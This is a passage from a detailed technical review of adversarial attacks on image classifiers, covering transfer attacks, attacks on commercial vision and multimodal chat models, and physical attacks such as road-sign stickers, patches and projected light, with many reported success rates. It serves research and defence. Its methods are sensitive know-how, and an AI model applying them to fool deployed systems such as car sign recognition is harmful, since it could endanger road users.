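In *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022), Zhang, Benz and colleagues dispute the claim that iteration harms transfer. They attribute the older results partly to the small changes that short iterative attacks make. FGSM always uses the full budget. In a 20-step attack with steps of one level, however, a pixel value that rises 14 times and falls 6 times ends only 8 levels from where it started.

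In their experiments, transfer success rose with the Euclidean length of the change. With a fixed step size, it also rose with the number of steps, and the plain iterative attack eventually transferred better than FGSM. They point out that length can't be the whole explanation. If it were, an iterative attack could never overtake FGSM, whose change is already as long as the budget allows.

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* had reported the opposite trend, with the plain attack's transfer success falling as the number of steps rose from one to ten. In that experiment, the steps added up to the budget however many there were, so any value that reversed direction finished short of its limit. Zhang and colleagues kept the step size fixed, so extra steps let such values make up the lost distance. *LGV* (2022) also found that the plain attack's transfer success on all eight of its target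 networks kept improving until about 50 steps.

Zhang and colleagues also recorded how far down the target's list of 1,000 classes the correct class fell. They made examples on a ResNet-50 with 20 steps of 4/255 and tested them on a DenseNet-121, comparing three losses:

- The Carlini-Wagner loss fooled the target on 76.5% of images and moved the correct class to an average rank of 15.
- Cross-entropy fooled it on 75.4%, with an average rank of 34.
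- Their own loss, which lowers the correct class's score and raises all the others equally, fooled it on 75.8%, with an average rank of 72.

The three attacks look equally strong by top-1 error but differ greatly in how far down they push the correct class in the ranking. Their order by this measure is the same as on the source network, where the correct class had average ranks of 390, 753 and 1,000. This is hard to reconcile with a general trade-off between strength and transfer.

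### Momentum, several sources and input diversity

Momentum, which adds past gradients to the current one, was the first widely used remedy for the poor transfer of iterative attacks. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* tested it on four normally trained ImageNet networks, using only images that the networks classified correctly before the attack. The table averages its results at a perturbation budget of 16/255, with ten steps for the iterative attacks.

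| Source of the examples | FGSM | Plain iterative | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network (12 pairings) | 28.6% | 24.2% | 52.4% |
| Three networks together (4 held-out targets) | 40.1% | 57.8% | 78.8% |

With a single source model, FGSM beat the plain iterative attack in ten of the twelve pairings, but the iterative attack with momentum beat both in all twelve. Momentum keeps the attack's direction steadier, which may help it avoid weak spots specific to the source model. It also increases the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which partly corrects the problem Zhang and colleagues later identified.

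In the second row, even the plain iterative attack beats FGSM when it has three sources. The attacker averages the scores that enter each network's softmax and attacks the average as if it came from one model. An example that has to fool all three networks can't depend much on the details of any one of them. This result supports the idea that iterative attacks overfit to their source, but it also undermines the advice to use one step, since an attacker can reduce overfitting by adding sources. The extra computation is modest, as ten steps on three networks take 30 gradient evaluations, compared with three for FGSM.

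Making examples on several networks at once also helps against networks trained to resist transferred examples. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* tested three networks produced by the ensemble adversarial training of Tramèr and colleagues. Momentum examples made on a single normal network fooled them at most 26.1% of the time. Those made on six networks with 20 steps fooled the three 37.6%, 40.3% and 23.3% of the time, compared with 15.4%, 15.0% and 6.4% for FGSM. Each set of six included the other two defended networks, so the attacker needed access to models with a similar defence.

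Another remedy, input diversity, randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient. A change that works at many sizes and positions is less likely to depend on how the source model processes one version of the image. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), an attack that included this method reached an average success rate of 73.0% against the top defences and official baselines from the 2017 competition, 6.6 percentage points higher than the winning attack. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) examines cases in which resizing instead weakens transfer, so testing a defence with it would underestimate the threat.

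### Targeted attacks need more steps

An untargeted example transfers if the target model makes any mistake, even a different one from the source model's. A targeted example has to make both models predict the same chosen class, and early attempts to transfer such examples mostly failed. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, traced part of the failure to stopping after 20 steps or fewer, a practice carried over from untargeted work. Untargeted attacks converge quickly, but targeted ones were still improving well beyond 20 steps.

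They also recommended a simpler loss, the negative of the target class's score before the softmax. With cross-entropy, the slope with respect to that score is p − 1, where p is the source model's probability for the target class. This slope shrinks towards zero as the attack succeeds on the source model, while the slope of the simpler loss is always −1. The shrinking doesn't affect signed steps unless the gradient rounds to zero, but the two losses also have gradients in different directions, because minimizing cross-entropy also lowers the scores of other classes, and the simpler loss doesn't depend on those scores.

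*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) reports targeted success rates after 20, 100 and 300 steps, using this loss with momentum, input diversity and a smoothed gradient. For one pair of networks, the success rate rose from 31.4% at 20 steps to 64.0% at 100 and 71.8% at 300. For a harder pair, it rose from 3.1% to 8.6% and then 10.9%.

Adding more steps helps little without the other improvements. *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (2022) used the same loss for targeted attacks transferred from a ResNet-50 to an Inception v3.

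| Attack | 10 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Momentum | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Input diversity | 0.2% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| Admix | 1.4% | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| Admix with reverse perturbation | 1.4% | 5.7% | 19.6% |

Admix blends a little of another image into the input before computing the gradient. Reverse perturbation first adds the small change that most weakens the attack, then computes the gradient, which favours examples that still work when disturbed. Momentum, which is very useful in untargeted attacks, made no difference here. Zhao and colleagues found the same and suggest that momentum only steadies the direction of the steps, while input diversity makes that direction less specific to the source model.

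### How the attacks rank in a 2026 benchmark

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* and tested them under common settings. The table gives error rates for untargeted examples made on a ResNet-50 at a budget of 16/255, averaged over the other models tested. The iterative attacks take ten steps.

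| Attack | Seven undefended networks | Five defences |
|---|---|---|
| Plain iterative | 19.6% | 24.6% |
| FGSM | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| Momentum | 34.3% | 31.5% |
| Momentum with input diversity | 50.9% | 38.1% |
| MEF | 86.7% | 60.3% |
| OPS | 96.5% | 82.0% |

MEF looks for examples that keep working when the image changes slightly. OPS combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image. Some of the errors counted in the figures for defences were not caused by an attack. For example, one adversarially trained network had an error rate of about 40% under each of FGSM, the plain attack and the momentum attack, probably because it misclassifies many clean images.

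FGSM still beats the plain iterative attack here, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. But they used ten steps of 1.6/255, which add up to exactly the budget, so their test can't show whether the cause is overfitting or changes that are too small. With the same source architecture, image set and budget, Zhang and colleagues' 20 steps of 4/255 fooled a MobileNet v2 on 77.3% of images. In the benchmark, the plain attack fooled that architecture on 33.6% and FGSM on 48.2%. For Inception v3, the longer attack reached 34.8%, just above FGSM's 32.8%. These comparisons are rough, because the two studies may have used different trained weights, and Wang and colleagues note that recent versions of ResNet are more robust. Still, the comparisons suggest that the plain attack's settings are a substantial reason it came last.

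The best attacks also use far more than one gradient evaluation at each of their ten steps. An attack that averages the gradients of 20 altered copies at each step needs 200 evaluations per image. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting this extra computation. They also found that several papers introduced new methods without comparing them to older ones that did at least as well.

The benchmark allows 300 steps for targeted attacks. L2T, the strongest of these attacks on undefended networks, learns which combination of image transformations to apply at each step. It made the seven undefended networks predict the chosen class for 77.6% of images on average, but the adversarially trained network did so for only 0.2%.

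### Commercial services and vision-language models

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence outside the laboratory for the old rule that one-step examples transfer better. It tested image recognition services from Alibaba, Baidu, Amazon and Google, using nine attacks and 180 combinations of attack and source model. Transfer attacks did poorly on average, but one-step methods did better than iterative ones, and the paper recommends FGSM for attacking object classification.

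None of the nine attacks used momentum or input diversity. The iterative group also included DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which are designed to keep the change small. Mao and colleagues found that transfer success correlated far more strongly with the Euclidean length of the change than with its max-norm. Their result is a good reason to prefer FGSM to the older iterative attacks, but it doesn't show that FGSM would beat those that use momentum or input diversity.

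Examples made by plain iteration also transfer poorly between vision-language models, which match images with text. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports attacks that try to stop a model from ranking the right caption first. PGD examples made on ALBEF succeeded 94.8% of the time on ALBEF, 33.8% on a similar model, TCL, and 21.9% on a version of CLIP. SGA and DRA, two attacks designed for vision-language models, succeeded 87.1% and 88.5% of the time on TCL, and 63.4% and 69.0% on CLIP.

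Targeted attacks that run for many steps now transfer well to commercial chat models that accept images. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), the attacker tries to make a model respond to one image as if it were another. Average success on six commercial models, including GPT-5.4, rose from 69.5% with 100 steps to 85.5% with 300. It was 82.5% with 400 steps and 84.5% with 500, so success stopped improving at about 300 steps. Earlier work on targeted transfer had usually allowed only a fifteenth as many.

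## The digital and physical domains, and attacks built for the physical one

A transfer attack on an online service ends with the attacker uploading an image file. In a physical attack on a road sign, each passing car's camera makes the file. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, write the model's output in this physical case as

f(d(x + δ))

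Here d stands for everything that can change the attacker's design before it reaches the model, including the printer's inks, the light, the viewpoint, the camera and any cropping. In a digital attack, the output is f(x + δ).

Jiakai Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in a survey also called *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, divide these distortions into those that arise when the object is manufactured and those that arise when a camera or another sensor re-samples it. A manufacturing error, such as a printer's colour error, doesn't change once the sticker is printed, so an attacker can make several prints and keep the best one. Re-sampling conditions such as distance and light change from one video frame to the next, so a single sticker has to work under all of them.

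### Where the boundary runs

Whether an attack is digital or physical depends on whether the attacker can change the data directly or can change the world that a sensor records. Later processing of the data doesn't affect this classification. For example, an attack through a website that shrinks every uploaded picture is still digital, even though the shrinking, like a sensor, alters the input before it reaches the model. The attacker can often run the same shrinking function themselves.

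| Case | What the attacker alters | Domain |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker on a camera lens | Light on its way to the sensor | Physical |
| Pattern on a screen that a camera films | Light in the scene | Physical |
| Altered sound from a loudspeaker | Sound reaching a microphone | Physical |
| Marks on a paper form before scanning | Ink on paper | Physical |
| Edits to the scan afterwards | A file | Digital |
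| Billboard in a simulated street | A file | Digital, as a model of a physical attack |
| Patch pasted into photographs | A file | Digital, whatever its intended use |

A sticker on the camera lens is a physical attack that leaves the object in view untouched. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) printed small dots on a mostly transparent sticker, which appeared as faint blurs in the camera's images. In tests on real video with five pairs of classes, the classifier gave the attackers' chosen label 52% of the time on average, and its accuracy fell to 27%. One sticker affects every picture the camera takes, so it works like a universal perturbation, but the attacker needs physical access to the camera.

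Lian, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Attack Anything*, displayed a pattern on an LED screen behind a bottle, filmed the scene and tested whether detectors still found the bottle. They also tested a digital attack by pasting patterns into the backgrounds of stored photographs. In the digital test, one detector, YOLOv5x, fell from 0.689 to 0.261 in mean average precision, a standard measure of how well a detector finds and labels objects. Random noise in the background lowered it to 0.593. These figures don't measure how well the screen worked, because no camera recorded the pasted patterns.

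Physical attacks can differ greatly in difficulty. A scanner holds a form flat at a fixed distance under its own light, so it distorts the attacker's marks far less than a moving camera distorts a road sign. In audio attacks, the distortions come from the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone.

Testing an attack on a simulated street doesn't involve printing it or photographing it, but the simulator can still compute perspective, shadows and weather. The test therefore provides evidence about the distortions the simulator's programmers included. According to Wei and colleagues, most research on hiding vehicles from detectors has used simulators or toy cars because of safety and cost.

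Digitally pasted patches are the easiest attacks to misclassify, because papers often call them physical. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) evaluates sticker attacks without making the stickers. It describes the measured accuracy as a lower bound for real stickers, since distortions from making and photographing them would probably weaken the attack. That is reasonable for the same patch, but an attacker can also design a patch to account for the distortions. Some images that Xu and colleagues designed this way fooled a classifier more often as photographs than as digital files.

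### Averaging over many views

An ordinary adversarial image can depend on exact pixel positions. In *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017), Inception v3 classified an adversarial picture of a cat as "desktop computer". Enlarging the picture by 0.2% made "tabby cat" the more probable label again.

For example, suppose a wrong class's score depends on a row of pixels. Each unit of brightening raises the score by 1.2 at an odd-numbered pixel and lowers it by 0.8 at an even-numbered one. With a max-norm budget of ε, the best digital attack brightens the odd pixels and darkens the even ones, which raises the score by 2ε per pair. If the camera shifts so that this pattern lands one pixel to the side, every change lowers the score, for a total drop of 2ε per pair.

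If both positions are equally likely, brightening any pixel raises the score by 0.2 on average, so the attack that raises the average score most brightens every pixel. It gains only 0.4ε per pair, but does so in both positions. To match the original effect, the attacker would need a change five times as large.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, turned this idea into a general method called expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker chooses a set T of random transformations t, such as rotations and changes of brightness, and looks for an altered image x′ that maximises

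average over t of [log P(target class | t(x′)) − λ · distance(t(x′), t(x))]

The first term rewards a high probability for the target class after the transformation. The second penalises visible change, also measured after the transformation, and λ sets the balance between them. At each step, the attacker draws a batch of transformations, computes a gradient through each one, and updates the image with their average.

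The transformation can also be a 3D rendering. For a given viewpoint and lighting, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of pixels from the object's surface pattern, plus a constant. The gradient therefore passes back through the same weights. For example, one surface pixel might contribute to three picture pixels with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If those picture pixels have slopes of 2, −1 and 1, the surface pixel's slope is 1 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9.

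Robustness to more transformations generally requires a larger change, as in the striped example. By the paper's per-pixel measure, the average change was about 100 times larger for 3D objects than for flat images. EOT doesn't guarantee success under conditions outside the chosen set, and some sets are too wide for any attack to succeed. For example, no change to the image would work if a transformation replaced every pixel with random noise.

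### Colours, smooth patterns and patches

Printers can't reproduce every colour, so *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) uses a penalty called the non-printability score, taken from earlier work on face recognition. The score multiplies each colour's distances from all the printable colours, then adds up the products for all the colours in the pattern. If a printer could make only the grey levels 0.1 and 0.8, a pixel at 0.8 would score zero and a pixel at 0.5 would score 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12.

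Athalye and colleagues instead treated colour error as another random transformation. They found that colours varied between their 3D prints, so a fixed list of printable colours would not have described the printer well.

Many physical attacks also penalise total variation, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels, because a camera may not capture sharp changes. In the striped example, the penalty is high because neighbouring pixels differ by 2ε, while uniform brightening has no penalty.

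A third adaptation is to limit the area the attacker can change instead of how much each pixel can change. The attacker can then choose any colours within a patch but can't change anything outside it. Eykholt and colleagues shaped their patches to look like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs. Another group used EOT to make a patch that causes a classifier to label whatever is next to it as a toaster. Such patches survive distance and blur better than faint noise does, but people can see them. *ShapeShifter* (2018) calls its altered stop signs overt and says that a person would probably notice the changes but still recognise a stop sign.

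Li and colleagues worked in the opposite order. They first photographed real dots through the lens and modelled how they looked, then searched only over the positions and colours of dots they knew they could make.

### Using the real photograph

EOT depends on how well the random transformations imitate reality. Xu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by putting real photographs into the calculation. A printer and a camera provide no gradients, so they use the straight-through estimator, which works in three stages:

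1. Print the current design and photograph it.
2. Run the model on the photograph, and use a backward pass to find the slope for each pixel in the photograph.
3. Apply those slopes to the design, as if the design and the photograph were the same image.

They write d(x + δ) as x + δ + C and treat C, the difference between the photograph and the file, as a constant. The real distortion therefore enters the forward pass but not the backward pass. The 2018 work on obfuscated gradients had used the same technique to break defences whose image processing blocks gradients.

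Xu and colleagues argue that the sign of the approximate gradient is always right, because brightening a pixel in the file also brightens it in the photograph. This is true if the distortion only shifts colours, but it can fail if the distortion mixes neighbouring pixels. Suppose a printer replaces each odd pixel and the even pixel beside it with their average. In the striped example, the true slope is then 0.2 for both pixels, but the estimator gives 1.2 and −0.8. Following the estimator therefore produces stripes, which the printer averages away.

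Their own results suggest that such errors matter. The loss on their photographs stayed well below the loss that digital attacks reached, and they name imperfect cropping, which misaligns pixels, as one possible reason.

A patch inside a larger scene appears small and at an angle, so it makes no sense to treat the photograph and the design as the same image. The backward pass therefore uses a simple differentiable renderer, which places the flat patch at the right position and angle but ignores lighting and weather. The forward pass still uses the full scene.

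### Steps and cost

Nearly all attacks built for the physical world are iterative, but an attacker could make a one-step version by averaging the gradients from 30 views and taking one signed step. This would count as one-step because the 30 gradient evaluations don't depend on each other.

A single signed gradient step would work poorly for a patch with no limit on its colours. A step large enough to use the full colour range would push every colour value to its minimum or maximum, and the gradient at the starting pattern is of little use for predicting the loss that far away. The penalties for unprintable colours and rough patterns also depend on the current pattern, so the attacker has to recompute them as the pattern changes.

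An attack that takes 1,000 steps and averages over 30 views at each step uses 30,000 gradient evaluations, as many as a 20-step attack on 1,500 images. At the speed Liu and colleagues measured for an ImageNet network, it would take about a minute and a half, plus any rendering time. The attacker runs this computation once per object, so if a camera then records the object in 10,000 frames, the attack averages three gradient evaluations per frame.

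Rendering views can take longer than computing gradients. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 views and kept up to 80% of each batch for the next step. Over 1,000 steps, keeping 80% would reduce the number of new viewpoints from 40,000 to about 8,000, but not the number of gradient evaluations, because the surface pattern changes at every step and the model has to process every view again.

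When an attack relies on real photographs, the number of prints matters more than the computation. Xu and colleagues needed 113 prints to test FGSM and 12-step PGD at four budgets, because each update required a new print. A 1,000-step attack with 30 photographs per step would take 1,000 prints and 30,000 photographs. Attackers who want many steps and many views therefore have good reason to simulate the distortions instead.

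### The 2017 dispute over viewpoint

Most of these techniques date from 2017 and 2018, when researchers disagreed about whether physical attacks threatened self-driving cars. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that such attacks did not, because a moving car's camera captures a sign from many distances and angles.

They photographed stop signs from a car, cropped 100 of the photographs to the sign and attacked each with FGSM, the basic iterative method and L-BFGS. The target was YOLO, an object detector, which has to find the objects in a scene and draw a box around each, while a classifier only labels the picture it receives. They gave FGSM a very large budget, 51/255, so that a weak attack could not explain the result. They then printed the altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres.

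The table gives the destruction rate, the share of examples that fool the model as digital files but stop fooling it after they are printed and photographed.

| Attack on YOLO | 0.5 metres | 1.5 metres |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78% | 82% |
| Basic iterative method | 32% | 86% |
| L-BFGS | 51% | 93% |

The iterative attack survived printing fairly well at close range but mostly failed at three times the distance. But when Lu and colleagues computed the examples on a sign classifier instead, FGSM worked better farther away, with its destruction rate falling from 70% at 0.5 metres to 22% at 1.5 metres. They concluded that a given perturbation works best at a particular distance.

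Some of these rates come from small samples. The percentages match fractions of the signs whose unaltered prints the model recognised at the same distance. For YOLO, there were 65 such signs at 0.5 metres and 28 at 1.5 metres. For the examples made on the classifier, there were 20 and 9, so the 22% probably represents two of the nine signs.

They also attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely misread the altered signs. In one run it labelled a sign as a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the rest. They argued that a few errors would do little harm because a car could take a majority vote over many frames.

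All three attacks were designed for a single fixed view, so the experiment could not show whether an attack designed for many views would also fail. Lu and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and asked whether anyone could make an example that worked under most viewing conditions.

Athalye answered within days. The post of 17 July presented images that kept fooling a classifier under random changes of scale, rotation, position and noise. These were still digital tests, but the full study of EOT added physical objects. It gave three main results, all for randomly chosen target classes on Inception v3:

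- For 1,000 flat images, the model gave the target label under 96.4% of random transformations on average.
- For 200 combinations of a simulated 3D object and a target class, the average was 83.4%, with much lower figures for some.
- In 100 photographs of a 3D-printed turtle, the model answered "rifle" in 82 and "turtle" in only 2. In 100 photographs of a printed baseball, it answered "espresso" in 59 and "baseball" in 10.

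The printed objects show that changing viewpoints do not always defeat an attack, but they are weaker evidence about changing distances. The simulated camera distances ranged only from 2.5 to 3.0, a factor of 1.2. The two distances in the printed-sign test differed by a factor of 3, and a car approaching a sign covers a much wider range.

### The road-sign study

Eykholt and colleagues tested distance more directly. They optimised their patterns over both artificial transformations and real photographs of signs taken at different distances and angles, arguing that artificial transformations alone can miss subtle physical effects. Athalye and colleagues countered that collecting so many photographs may be too expensive for some objects.

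They attacked two sign classifiers with full knowledge of the weights. LISA-CNN recognises 17 types of American sign, and GTSRB-CNN recognises German signs, except that they replaced the German stop signs with American ones. They photographed each altered sign from 15 positions between 5 and 40 feet away. They also filmed some signs from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. The table gives the share of images that the classifier labelled as the attackers' target, which for the stop signs was a speed limit.

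| Altered sign | Classifier | 15 fixed positions | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign covered by a poster | LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% |
| Stop sign with abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stop sign with graffiti-style stickers | LISA-CNN | 66.7% | – |
| Right-turn sign covered by a poster | LISA-CNN | 73.3% | – |
| Stop sign with abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 80% | 87.5% |

The graffiti-style stickers failed at five of the 15 positions, all 5 or 10 feet from the sign, and succeeded at every position from 15 to 40 feet, so distance did not stop this attack.

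Lu, Sibai and colleagues offered an explanation in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017). Eykholt and colleagues had cropped each image to the sign by hand and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it. A sign 40 feet away therefore filled the image as much as one 5 feet away, which removed most of the effect of distance. A real car must first find the sign, and detectors place their boxes imprecisely, so the pattern would reach the classification stage at varying positions and sizes.

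To test this, Lu and colleagues ran YOLO and another detector, Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos from the road-sign study. Both found the altered stop signs about as well as real ones.

The objection to cropping is sound, but Eykholt and colleagues had designed the stickers for two small classifiers, not for YOLO or Faster R-CNN, so the test shows only that the stickers did not transfer to those detectors. It does not show whether stickers designed for a detector would work. A later check by Eykholt and colleagues suggests that imprecise boxes weaken the attack without stopping it. When they cropped images at random but kept most of the sign in the picture, LISA-CNN gave the target label for 70% of images and GTSRB-CNN for 60%. The rates for any wrong label were 90% and 100%.

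In December 2017, three of the sceptics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, which showed attacks that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including with physical objects, though they needed large changes. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) extended the road-sign method, using posters or stickers to make detectors miss a stop sign and other stickers to make them detect stop signs that didn't exist. Both sides had been partly right, since attacks could survive changes of viewpoint, but only if the attacker designed them to, usually with changes that people can see.

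### Vehicles, faces and surveillance

Attacks on cars can also target things other than signs. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes a test in which markings on the road led Tesla's Autopilot to follow a fake lane into oncoming traffic. Another group tried a translucent patch on a Tesla Model X. Wei and colleagues explain that the patch goes on the camera lens and blurs part of the picture, so the attacker needs access to the car.

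In face recognition, some attackers use light instead of printed objects. Wei and colleagues describe a hat fitted with infrared LEDs and a method that projects patterns onto a face. An attacker can adjust a projected pattern to suit the conditions, whereas a printed pattern that fails has to be remade. One sticker attack that relies on querying a recognition service reduced the number of queries from thousands to about a dozen by choosing the sticker's position and pattern together.

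Xu and colleagues attacked a vehicle and pedestrian detector in CARLA, a driving simulator. They placed a painting in each of 20 street scenes and altered the painting slightly. The table gives the detector's AP50, a version of average precision that counts a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true box enough.

| Picture in the scene | Full scene used in the forward pass | AP50 |
|---|---|---|
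| Unaltered painting | – | 43.3% |
| Change of up to 2/255 | Yes | 33.2% |
| Change of up to 4/255 | Yes | 17.1% |
| Change of up to 8/255 | Yes | 4.2% |
| No limit on the change | No | 38.7% |
| No limit on the change | Yes | 0% |

The last two rows show that a patch designed without the simulator's full rendering in the forward pass did less damage than a barely visible change designed with it, even though the patch's colours were unrestricted. A patch may therefore do badly in a realistic test simply because its designer ignored the distortions.

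At 8/255, the detector missed 436 objects, up from 306 with the unaltered painting, and its false alarms on empty background rose from 15 to 110. But these patches were not tested with a moving viewpoint. Xu and colleagues leave combining them with EOT to future work, so the result doesn't show that a barely visible patch would work on a street, where light and camera position change.

### Commercial sign recognition

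Most road-sign results come from research models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial system, using altered signs that consistently fooled a car's sign recognition in real driving.

In a wider test, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that such success is uncommon. They tried published attacks on four car models from leading brands. They computed the sticker patterns on public models, then tested whether the stickers could hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from the cars. They estimate that the results apply to at least 33% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023.

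Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and source model, 28 had no effect, for an overall success rate of 6.7%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. Poor copies of the attacks don't explain the gap, because on the original papers' research models, Wang and colleagues' versions succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with published rates of 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, including one whose original paper had reported a transfer rate of less than 20%.

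Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gap to a design they call spatial memorisation. Once the car detects a sign, it stores the sign's type and location until it has driven past. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, while an attack that makes the car detect a sign that isn't there has to succeed only once.

Suppose an attack works in half of all frames and the car checks five independent frames. A sticker meant to hide a sign succeeds in all five with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A fake sign succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. In practice, a sticker that works in one frame will often work in the next, so the frames are not independent and hiding a sign is probably easier than this calculation suggests.

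Because a car may remember signs it has already recognised, an attack's success rate per frame is a poor guide to whether the car will miss a sign. In the road-sign study, abstract stickers produced the target label in 84.8% of frames from a moving car. That attack would succeed if the car took a majority vote across frames, but if the car remembered the first stop sign it recognised, one correct frame among the remaining 15.2% could be enough to defeat the attack. When Wang and colleagues rescored attacks with published success rates of about 50% to 90%, some fell to 6.6% or less, even with full access to the model.

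A successful attack doesn't have to cause an accident. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that self-driving cars already have to cope with stop signs that have blown over, junctions where a sign is missing, and pedestrians wearing shirts with road signs on them. A car that can handle a missing sign safely has some protection against a hidden one, however the attacker hid it.

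## One-step and iterative attacks compared on printed images

An attacker can print an adversarial image file without adapting the attack to a camera. Kurakin and colleagues ran the best-known test of how well one-step and iterative examples survive printing and photographing in 2016, using the output of FGSM and two iterative methods.

### The 2016 photo experiment

Kurakin and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with full access to its weights, at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. For each combination of method and budget, they drew 102 ImageNet images at random. They printed each clean image and its altered version on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone. A program then used QR codes in the corners of the page to crop out the individual images.

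The researchers held the phone by hand in ordinary indoor light, pointing it roughly straight at the printout. If the program couldn't read one of the corner codes, they discarded the photo. This usually removed 3–6% of the images.

The destruction rate measures how often an attack fails to survive being printed and photographed. It is the share of successfully attacked images that the model classified correctly again in the photo, counting only images it had classified correctly before they were altered.

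The table gives the results at a budget of 16/255.

| | FGSM | Basic iterative method | Iterative least-likely-class method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on altered files | 36.3% | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| Accuracy on photos of altered images | 36.4% | 49.0% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy on photos of clean images | 79.8% | 72.9% | 71.1% |
| Destruction rate | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |

Printing the images reversed the ranking of the three attacks by success rate. The least-likely-class method fooled the model on almost every digital image but was the least successful after printing, while FGSM went from least to most successful.

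The destruction rates most likely correspond to 6 of 48 images for FGSM, 21 of 52 for the basic iterative method and 52 of 72 for the least-likely-class method. If so, 42 FGSM examples survived, compared with 31 and 20 for the two iterative methods. Accuracy on FGSM images barely changed because about as many images became misclassified when photographed as became correctly classified.

A photo counts as a survivor if the model gives it any wrong label, so the 20 surviving least-likely-class examples need not have kept the attacker's chosen label. Measured by top-5 accuracy, the attacks were less effective on photos than on files. The least-likely-class method pushed the correct class out of the top five for 99% of files but 16.7% of photos, compared with 25.0% of photos for the basic iterative method and 32.3% for FGSM.

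### How firm the ranking is

FGSM had the lowest destruction rate at all four budgets. But the destruction rate, like the transfer rate, doesn't account for how many images each attack initially fooled, so it isn't enough to decide which attack to print. FGSM's lead is less certain when measured by accuracy on the photos.

At 16/255, accuracy was 12.6 points lower under FGSM than under the basic iterative method. With about 100 images per condition, the standard error of that gap (the typical size of its chance variation) is about 7 points, so the gap is 1.8 standard errors, slightly less than the two that researchers usually require. At 4/255 the order was reversed, with 52.9% accuracy under FGSM and 48.0% under the basic iterative method.

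However, each condition used its own random set of images, and some sets were harder to classify than others even without an attack. The next table shows accuracy on photos of the clean images, then on photos of the altered ones.

| Budget | FGSM | Basic iterative method | Iterative least-likely-class method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 65.7% → 54.5% | 70.7% → 62.6% | 71.6% → 68.6% |
| 4/255 | 72.5% → 52.9% | 63.7% → 48.0% | 76.8% → 75.8% |
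| 8/255 | 70.6% → 49.0% | 72.5% → 51.0% | 76.5% → 69.6% |
| 16/255 | 79.8% → 36.4% | 72.9% → 49.0% | 71.1% → 60.0% |

The exception at 4/255 comes from the choice of images. The set used for the basic iterative method was unusually hard, with only 63.7% of the clean photos classified correctly. FGSM reduced accuracy by 19.6 percentage points relative to its clean photos, compared with 15.7 for the basic iterative method.

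The same correction widens FGSM's lead over the basic iterative method at 16/255 to 19.5 points, which is more than two standard errors. At the three smaller budgets, the lead was between 0.1 and 3.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that FGSM works better on printed images at 16/255, but little evidence about which method is better at smaller budgets. Both methods clearly beat the least-likely-class method at 8/255 and 16/255.

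The 2017 stop-sign test by Lu and colleagues did not reproduce the ranking. At half a metre, FGSM examples made using a detector survived printing much less often than those from the basic iterative method. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes that in the 2016 photos the printed image was always directly in front of the camera, with only small variations in distance and angle, so those photos can't show how distance affects the ranking.

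### Images selected in advance

An attacker with a copy of the model can test each file before printing it and keep only the most promising ones. Kurakin and colleagues simulated this by selecting 102 images for each condition. For each image, the model had to classify the clean file correctly, rank the correct class outside its top five for the altered file, and give its top prediction a probability of at least 0.8. The table compares destruction rates for the random and the selected images.

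| Budget | FGSM, random | FGSM, selected | Basic iterative, random | Basic iterative, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 61.1% | 49.5% | 71.7% | 80.8% |
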